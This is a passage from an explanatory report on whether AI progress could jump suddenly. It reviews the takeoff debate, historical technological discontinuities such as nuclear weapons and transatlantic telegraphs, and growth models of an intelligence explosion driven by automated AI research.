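AI has since advanced far beyond school contests, but this has not settled whether its capability will jump suddenly. Coding assistants went from weak demonstrations to everyday tools over many releases, much as Christiano described, and spending on AI has climbed to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky's view also allowed for better coding assistants. The two men disagree most about events that have not happened yet, such as world output doubling in four years or an AI leaping to superintelligence.

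### Sorting the arguments into separate questions

Grace's review was an early attempt to replace this kind of debate with a list of arguments. She told the AI safety podcast AXRP (*AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, 2021) that her group tried to include every argument it had heard for a jump and every counterargument it could think of. The published page covers eleven arguments and describes what would strengthen most of them. Besides those already discussed, it includes the following.

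| Reason to expect a jump | Reply | What would strengthen the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences in brain size seem to bring large gains, so extra hardware may do the same for AI | If hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using a great deal of it | Data linking brain size to particular skills |
| One AGI can quickly become millions of copies | The copies replace slightly worse software that was just as easy to copy | Some other large jump for copying to amplify |
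| The first AGI may start high on a measure that nobody has moved before | An important new ability would also show on older, broader measures, such as profit | Important technologies that started high in the past |
| An AI good enough to replace a person in every respect will be far above human level in some | People can use its strong skills before it has all the others | Similar jumps when one technology replaced another |
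| Passing human level matters in a world that humans run | People differ widely in skill, and AI passes them at different times in different tasks | Evidence that the human range is very narrow |

Grace found none of the eleven arguments convincing and kept the question open. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper reached a similar conclusion, but it cited her and Christiano in support, so it is not fully independent. Both reviews start by assuming that jumps are rare in technology generally and ask whether AI is an exception. Yudkowsky objected to this approach when Christiano used it. An essay could equally treat a jump as the default and criticize each argument for smooth progress. Most of these arguments are weak enough that the conclusion depends largely on the starting assumption, which has to come from historical evidence.

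The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project took the inventory further by drawing the dispute as a diagram, with a node for each contested question and arrows between questions that bear on one another. Its members separated four things that people had been calling fast takeoff:

- whether AI-driven research will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes almost vertical over a wide range
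- whether ability will jump around human level for reasons other than self-improvement
- how fast the economy will grow once human-level AI has matured
- whether many projects will have such AI or only a few

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree about an intelligence explosion but disagree about a sudden jump. Other combinations are possible. The first human-level AI might arrive when there are many unused computers to run it on, which would produce a jump without self-improvement. An explosion might begin only after a slower period at human level. Even during an explosion, power could stay spread out if every project sped up at the same rate. Carlsmith makes similar distinctions, defining an intelligence explosion so that it need not come from one system improving itself.

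The project then divided the question of a jump into two cases. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the question is whether an AI with slightly too little compute is much less capable than one with enough. If software comes last, the questions are how many breakthroughs remain and whether the final one makes all the others work. The diagram treats breakthroughs as roughly equal in size, so with four to go the last would cover a quarter of the remaining distance, and with thirty it would cover about 3%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has listed four. Looking at past advances, the project roughly counted three major paradigms and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized steps. Its members had no settled definition of a breakthrough and left the number open.

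When arguments do yield a probability, it changes easily. After the 2021 exchange, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, that Christiano's slow-takeoff test would come true fell by about four points to 69%. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median rose from 5 to 7. People had mainly read more arguments, which can be a good reason to change one's mind, but the size of the change reflects the readers as much as it reflects AI.

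*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still describes the two positions much as they stood in 2021, and it explains why it is hard to tell from public evidence which is right. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think that capability and economic effects will rise together, while those who expect a rapid one think that acceleration could begin inside AI companies, before the new systems reach the economy. Evidence from the companies' own research would therefore be more useful. If that research speeds up in step with the share of the work that AI does, the long unproductive stretch that Yudkowsky's view requires becomes less plausible. If AI takes over most of the tasks and the pace hardly changes, a late jump remains possible, but Thorstad could also be right that the feedback is weak.

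## Historical cases of sudden technological progress

Historical records give some idea of how often technology in general has advanced suddenly. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected data on ships, bridges, explosives, telegraphs and many other technologies to find cases where performance jumped far ahead of its earlier trend. The group published its data and calculations in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), and Katja Grace described the patterns in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020).

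### How AI Impacts searched for jumps

The researchers began by collecting about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, and paid the public for tips. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that a strong historical example could earn $50 to $500. About fifty of the suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished, often because nobody could find usable figures.

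For each case, AI Impacts chose one or more measures of progress, favouring those that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily available data. A measure needed at least two earlier records to establish a trend. The researchers calculated the trend's average rate of progress between its first and last records, without fitting a curve to the points in between. They then expressed each jump as the number of years that progress would have taken at that rate, and counted jumps of 100 years or more as large.

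The last step was to judge which of the 39 large jumps were robust. Only 14 were, because many of the earlier records were sparse or erratic.

The investigation covered 37 or 38 technological trends (Grace's summary gives both counts). Sixty-three events produced a jump equal to at least ten years of earlier progress on some measure, and ten of these clearly exceeded a century. Of the other 53, which were smaller or less robust, five were clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and 48 were departures from trends too noisy or short to be very informative. Grace expected many small errors in the data but would have been surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

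| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
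| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
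| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### Three cases

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table. Over roughly a thousand years, the best chemical explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had about 4,500 times its power. An exponential curve through these rounded figures doubles every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, or some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' fuller data gives about 7,000. (On a straight line, the same leap would be worth three million years.)

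Grace lists several circumstances that may have contributed to the sudden progress in nuclear weapons. Fission was a newly discovered source of energy, and a chain reaction cannot sustain itself without a critical mass of material. By the time people understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in cost-effectiveness, because the first bombs were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power than conventional explosives.

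The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Aircraft were improving more quickly, but their speed did not count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, after sixteen more years of improvement in aircraft, and averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

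Ballistic missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if its engines first bring it to about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aircraft of the time. Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. That is encouraging for AI forecasters only if they track the right quantity before it starts to matter. An AI system could improve for years at parts of research and still be unable to complete a project unaided, and a record of completed projects would not show that improvement.

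AI Impacts expected penicillin to have caused a jump in some measure of syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses, but did not find one. American syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in broad use, and neither deaths nor cases departed from trend by ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Among patients who took their medicine, penicillin does not even seem to have worked much better than the drug it replaced, once called a "magic bullet". Penicillin was far less unpleasant to take, so progress might show up in the total burden of treatment, including suffering, but nobody has good figures for that, and treatment had already been improving very quickly.

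### What the jumps had in common, and how often they happened

Jumps were most common in product features that are desirable but aren't the product's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. These 16 measures averaged 4.6 jumps each, two of them large, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the three measures that approximated overall value, such as the price of books, had a jump that AI Impacts could confirm. This fits Grace's earlier argument that the things people care about most should improve most smoothly. But data on overall value is also the hardest to find, so jumps in it are easy to miss.

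Four of the ten large events came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. A new technology could not set these records until it had enough range to cross the ocean, and by then it was well ahead of existing ones. Some of the other records reflect one person's or one government's peculiar aims. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and its holds were never filled. Germany sacrificed accuracy and payload for range in the Paris Gun because it wanted to frighten Parisians. Projects like these pushed one feature far beyond what was useful and barely improved overall capability.

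A jump was often the start of a faster trend. Grace counted 15 measures whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The temperature record for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, people who have just seen a jump should prepare for further rapid progress rather than expect a pause in which to adapt.

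She gives the frequency of large, robust jumps in several ways:

- 32% of the trends had at least one.
- The average trend had 0.001 a year, or one per thousand years.
- 1.4% of new records were jumps of this size.
- On average, 14% of all the progress in a trend came from them.

These figures suggest very different odds of a large jump in AI. At one jump per thousand years, the chance of one in a given decade is about 1%. But a takeoff would involve an enormous amount of progress in a few years, so the rate per record may be more relevant. At 1.4% per record, a measure that sets fifty new records has about an even chance of at least one large jump, if the records are independent. Neither calculation is a forecast, but they show that how rare large jumps seem depends on whether one counts by years or by amount of progress.

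### Problems with the evidence

AI Impacts chose its cases by looking for jumps, so its 32% figure is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. The older records are also thin. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which many people regard as revolutionary, comes out 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead, but perhaps only because records of the machines in between have disappeared.

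Whether progress counts as sudden can also depend on exactly what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a 140-character message, this was a jump of two thousand years' worth of progress, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

*Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere's own set of case studies, puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead, because a longer ship did not appear until 1899. AI Impacts got its figure of 400 years by extrapolating the earlier growth in tonnage and weight. Warships of the period had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the jump is only 11 or 13 years. The result for the time it takes to travel round the world also depended on the method. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead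 of trend when Sempere measured time directly and 27.5 years ahead when he measured its logarithm.

### Broader samples

To estimate how common jumps are, researchers have to choose technologies without knowing whether they jumped. Sempere attempted this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Based on brief reading about each one and his own judgement, he thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

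That gives a rate of 24%, but Sempere guessed that only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in 50, which he rounded up to about 10%. A member of the AI Impacts project replied that the two studies shared eight technologies, and that Sempere had thought a big jump likely in nearly all of them, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three. Three out of eight is close to his guess of a third, though eight cases are too few to establish much.

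To estimate the yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology took to make its first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if that was later. The average was 88 years, or about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. Combining this rate with his estimate of the share of technologies that jump gives about 0.1% a year for a technology chosen at random, the same as AI Impacts' average. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Sempere borrowed AI Impacts' definition and a third of his answer is a guess. For AI, he raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, but admitted he had no principled way to make the adjustment.

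Researchers who study cost and performance curves tend to see more regularity. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether past trends could have predicted the costs of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Each shock permanently shifts the path, so forecasts further ahead are less certain. Farmer and Lafond tested the equation by repeatedly making forecasts from only the earlier data and comparing the errors with those the equation predicts. The equation worked well, and although trends did sometimes break, they didn't break often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

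Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, wrote that no known results demonstrated statistically reliable discontinuities in performance. They suspected that apparent jumps in fast-moving fields came from missing data points. That may well explain the early cotton gins, but it can't explain nuclear weapons, because there was no series of intermediate bombs that could be missing from the data. Park and Magee and AI Impacts disagree partly because they measure different things. Long-run curves for a whole field average over many designs, while AI Impacts looked at single records on narrow measures.

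A much larger study, *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026), analysed 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, Formula 1 racing and AI (385 tasks). Almost everywhere, new records came in bursts separated by long periods of stagnation. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take. A simple model reproduces this pattern by mixing two kinds of attempt. Some start from scratch, and others change one component of the best existing solution at a time, so that each success makes further small improvements possible.

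However, Yin and Wang counted how often records were broken, regardless of how small the improvement was. Long waits between small improvements would be "punctuated" by their definition but continuous by AI Impacts'. They also measured waiting time in attempts, not years. If AI systems eventually make most of the attempts, stagnation that once lasted a decade could last only weeks.

### Jumps within AI

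Most of the best-known advances in AI have been smaller jumps than their reputations suggest. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier contest results, though that trend is based on just two years of results. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows the best chess program's rating rising so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

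Much of AlphaGo's apparent leap in Go came from hardware. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* compared versions of the program and found that, with one graphics processor instead of eight, it would have been only slightly stronger than the leading programs before it. A sudden increase in spending can still produce a dangerous system, but outsiders have some chance of noticing the spending. In a discussion under Sempere's survey, when leading AI projects cost about $100 million, one participant calculated that a secret trillion-dollar project could get slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power at the time.

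Chess and Go are only two tasks, but *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) covers 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. Improvements tended to shrink as a benchmark aged, but their sizes varied widely. The fitted model implies that about one improvement in fifty is ten times larger than other recent ones. This rate is similar to AI Impacts' figure of 1.4% of records, but an improvement ten times the recent size may be worth far less than a century of progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise concluded that sudden, broad improvements in algorithms are rare but possible, and called the evidence highly limited.

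Better algorithms and more compute both raise benchmark scores. To separate the two, researchers estimate how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a smooth trend to hundreds of language models, and its estimates amount to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues asked whether that gain came in a few large steps or many small ones. They trained small language models, removed or replaced one component at a time, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same performance.

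Most of the components improved efficiency less than twofold, and together they improved it less than tenfold. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes text one piece at a time, with the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models rely. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change improved efficiency 352-fold at 2023 compute levels. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress has been "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

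The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters and frontier models have many thousands of times more. They also left out some methods, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and many small improvements that they did not test could explain some or all of the gap. Even if these explained all of it, the Transformer would still account for nearly 60% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

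Whether the Transformer counts as a jump depends on the measure. Its advantage over LSTMs was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. All the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed together produced about a 9.5-fold gain over eleven years, or 23% a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain would take about 21 years. But developers were also increasing training compute about fourfold each year, and at the combined growth rate of compute and algorithms, the same gain would take less than three years. The Transformer's benefits also arrived gradually, because its advantage grows with scale and developers had to build larger models to realize it.

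AI progress can look smooth even when its algorithms advance in steps. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed 7.5-fold. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) suggests that the smooth curve itself consists of separate steps. In its model, larger base models drove progress at first, and reasoning drove it after their growth slowed, so exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep coming.

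*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) counts three major breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models. That is about one every five years, so a trend line drawn over a decade or more already includes a few of them. Another breakthrough of similar size would hardly look like a jump from that trend. Forecasters would be surprised only by a much larger one, or by a long wait for the next.

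History also suggests that jumps are more likely early in a technology's development. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* points out that the first aircraft to fly more than a few kilometres were a sudden advance, while airliners now improve modestly from year to year. AI is already a fairly mature technology if developers can reach AGI by scaling up current systems, but if AGI needs a few new ideas, it will be early in its own development, when jumps like those in early aircraft are more likely.

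### Technologies that improve themselves

Large jumps in technological progress have happened before, so nobody can dismiss one in AI as unprecedented, but they are uncommon on any one measure in any one year. This history is limited evidence about a technology that does its own research. AI Impacts files its investigation under the pace of AI progress without feedback, and Sempere noted that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research.

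The closest precedents for AI speeding up its own development are only partial. Printing spread the knowledge that inventors used, and after it arrived, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Engineers use computers to design better computers, and Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Both examples suggest that feedback can speed up progress. But people still supplied the ideas, and the number of people and the speed at which they thought changed slowly.

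The history of ship sizes shows the risk of extrapolating an accelerating trend. A hyperbola fitted to warship sizes reached infinity in the late 1860s. Brunel's Great Eastern, which appeared about a decade before that date, lost money for years and remained the largest ship on many measures for about forty years. The earlier acceleration gave little sign of where it would end, although this case does not test self-improvement because ships do not design other ships.

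Compute is one possible limit for AI. If the most valuable algorithms work only at large scale, automated researchers might invent them quickly but then have to wait for enough chips to use them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this possibility but also gives a reason to doubt it. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they kept getting more compute, and an AI with a fixed supply might look for improvements that need less.

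*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that general AI ability should rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. It accepts that progress might still jump over calendar time, because research effort could surge if AI systems take over the research. AI Impacts measured historical jumps in calendar years, during which the supply of researchers usually changed slowly. None of its cases shows what happens when research on a technology multiplies within months because the technology has started doing the research.

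## Equations for AI that improves AI research

There is no historical record of a technology that does its own research, so economists and AI researchers have used equations to work out what might happen. The idea behind the equations comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

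Good's argument doesn't establish that each improvement makes the next one easier. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky framed this as a question about returns on reinvested intelligence, asking whether an AI that uses its extra ability to improve itself would reach the next improvement sooner or later than the last. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who expect diminishing returns or more basic constraints to prevent an explosion. Growth equations reduce this dispute to a few numbers that people can try to measure, though the equations can't settle it alone.

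### The growth law

Most of the equations start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In work on AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols describe what holds research back:

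- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because 2^0.6 is about 1.5.
- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate that a fixed team can achieve by about 29%.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of technology keeps falling. In Jones's account, technology grew exponentially only because the number of researchers did too.

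If AI does all the research, the labour supply depends on software. The number of AI researchers is the available compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff took the same approach in 1985, when he considered AI that speeds up the improvement of computer chips.

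If compute is fixed, a doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but ideas get harder to find by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

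Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the two possibilities in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many AIs. The first doubling needs two papers, so it takes two months. If the next two doublings need six and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months. If every later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes less time than the last, and any number of doublings fit into eight months.

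The same arithmetic applies to the full equation. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2, and the first doubling takes 6 months. Each later doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so the second takes 5.6 months and the third 5.2. All the doublings together take 6 / (1 − 0.933), or about 90 months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 7.5 years. Ord notes that people who use such models generally expect them to stop matching reality before then.

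In this example, the pace of progress rises slowly. It roughly triples in five years and takes 6.7 years to reach ten times its starting level, by which time efficiency has risen ten-billion-fold. If software on fixed hardware can't improve nearly that much, the acceleration will end before it becomes dramatic.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. The first three rows of this table have the same r and six-month first doubling, but their dates of divergence differ by up to ten years.

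| λ | β | r = λ/β | Exponent 1 + λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until the model diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 89% | 4.6 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 93% | 7.5 years |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 97% | 14.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 107% | Never |

Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while everyone else uses it for λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values usually differ. In the worked example, Ord's r is 1.1 and λ/β is 1.2.

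### Estimates of r

The same growth law describes research by people, so r can be estimated before AI has automated the work. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The central estimates were:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
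| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to current AI, and its range was 0.8 to 2.4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1.

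These figures come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they are probably too high for a world with fixed compute. Some advances, such as the Transformer, are far more useful at large scale, so part of the gain attributed to researchers may have come from increased compute. Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason.

Other problems could make the estimates of r too low, or wrong in either direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools for it to use. They also measure the compute needed to train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Counting the people who publish papers is a crude measure of research effort, and the result depends on how broadly the field is defined. The estimates are therefore good evidence that r is near 1, but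 weak evidence about whether it is above or below 1.

### How fast and how large an explosion could be

Progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson imagine that efficiency doubles in one month when AI first automates all AI research. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. For planning, the initial pace may therefore matter as much as whether r is above 1.

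That starting pace depends partly on how many AI researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce) per day. In tests of AI research, models used about half a million tokens on a task that takes a person a full working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

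Leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. Under the growth law, a thousand times as much labour would speed up progress about 63-fold if λ were 0.6. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might speed it up only three- to sixfold, by shortening the doubling time from about six months to one or two. They must be allowing for obstacles that the equation leaves out.

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then tried to estimate the size of the whole explosion. They thought there was about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%. A year of progress here means the progress made in a year at the recent overall rate, including the contribution of growing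 compute.

Davidson and Houlden's model has four main inputs: the initial speed-up from automation, r, the returns to adding more researchers in parallel, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Nobody knows where those limits are. In a reply to readers, one author said he had asked various people how much efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and conceded that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulations allowed. He agreed that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Davidson and Houlden note in their post about the paper that their study and Eth and Davidson's both drew heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent.

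Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated a faster acceleration. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half. But a λ above 1 means adding researchers makes each of them more productive, which is the opposite of duplicated effort. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. The calculation also assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

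### Turns of the feedback loop

In the standard model, growth that is faster than exponential always diverges. Ord shows that this results from the particular equation used. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, the growth rate keeps rising but A never becomes infinite. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew. In general, A diverges only if the total time needed to pass through all higher levels is finite. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% therefore does not prove that A will diverge. If that pattern continued, growth would stay faster than exponential, but A would never become infinite.

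Ord's larger objection is that the standard model treats feedback as continuous. In practice, an AI helps design a successor, the developers build and train it, and only then can the successor help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time. If every turn takes the same time, A can't diverge in a finite time, however much each turn adds, because only a finite number of turns fit into that time.

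Divergence requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. In Solomonoff's version, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the process diverges after four years. The gain from each generation matters much less than its length, since even small, shrinking gains are enough if their total grows without limit.

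Ord thinks generation times are unlikely to fall anywhere near zero. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. The fastest loops would probably run out of improvements without better models from the slower ones. He expects growth to speed up while the generation time falls, become exponential, though very fast, once the generation time reaches a minimum, and level off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

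Eth and Davidson had already considered whether training time would prevent an explosion. They suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could make training three times faster and leave a tenfold gain for building a larger model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. They may be right for a few generations, but divergence requires training to keep getting shorter forever, and even a minimum of a few hours would rule it out. Ruling out divergence would not help planners much because, as Ord notes, if AI made progress ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, the world would still go through a decade of AI progress every year.

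Generation time also affects continuity, because each turn of the loop is a step. If each generation doubles efficiency and the turns get shorter, the steps stay the same size but come closer together, so a graph of progress looks like a smooth curve that gets steeper. If turns always take three months but each generation improves by more than the last, progress becomes less continuous as it speeds up. For example, if each turn adds the square of the current level, an AI that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The fifth turn is an 1,800-fold improvement, with no intermediate systems to study.

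At one doubling every six months, that last step equals about 5.4 years of progress. This is a large jump, but it is below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for historical jumps. Real steps would probably be less extreme than in this example, partly because loops of different lengths run at the same time and small updates fill some of the gaps between new models. Larger steps are still a reasonable worry. Ord warns that if each new model is a bigger advance on the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

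The worked example with r at 1.2 runs into this problem after about 3.7 years, halfway to its date of divergence. By then its doubling time has fallen to three months, roughly the length of a long training run today. If training still took three months, each later generation would have to more than double efficiency to stay on the curve. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Combined with the improvement from each generation, these reports would show whether progress was speeding up because generations were getting shorter or because each one brought a larger improvement.

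### Capability and efficiency

The standard model also treats research labour as interchangeable, so enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

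Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI accomplishes on them with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit how fast the whole project can go. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both to improve quickly enough. Each has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

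For efficiency, Tadepalli compares growth rates in the usual way. AI efficiency grew about 2.5-fold each year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, he uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every 131 days. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He then adjusts for how much a shortage of work on one task holds back the others.

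| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulated draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
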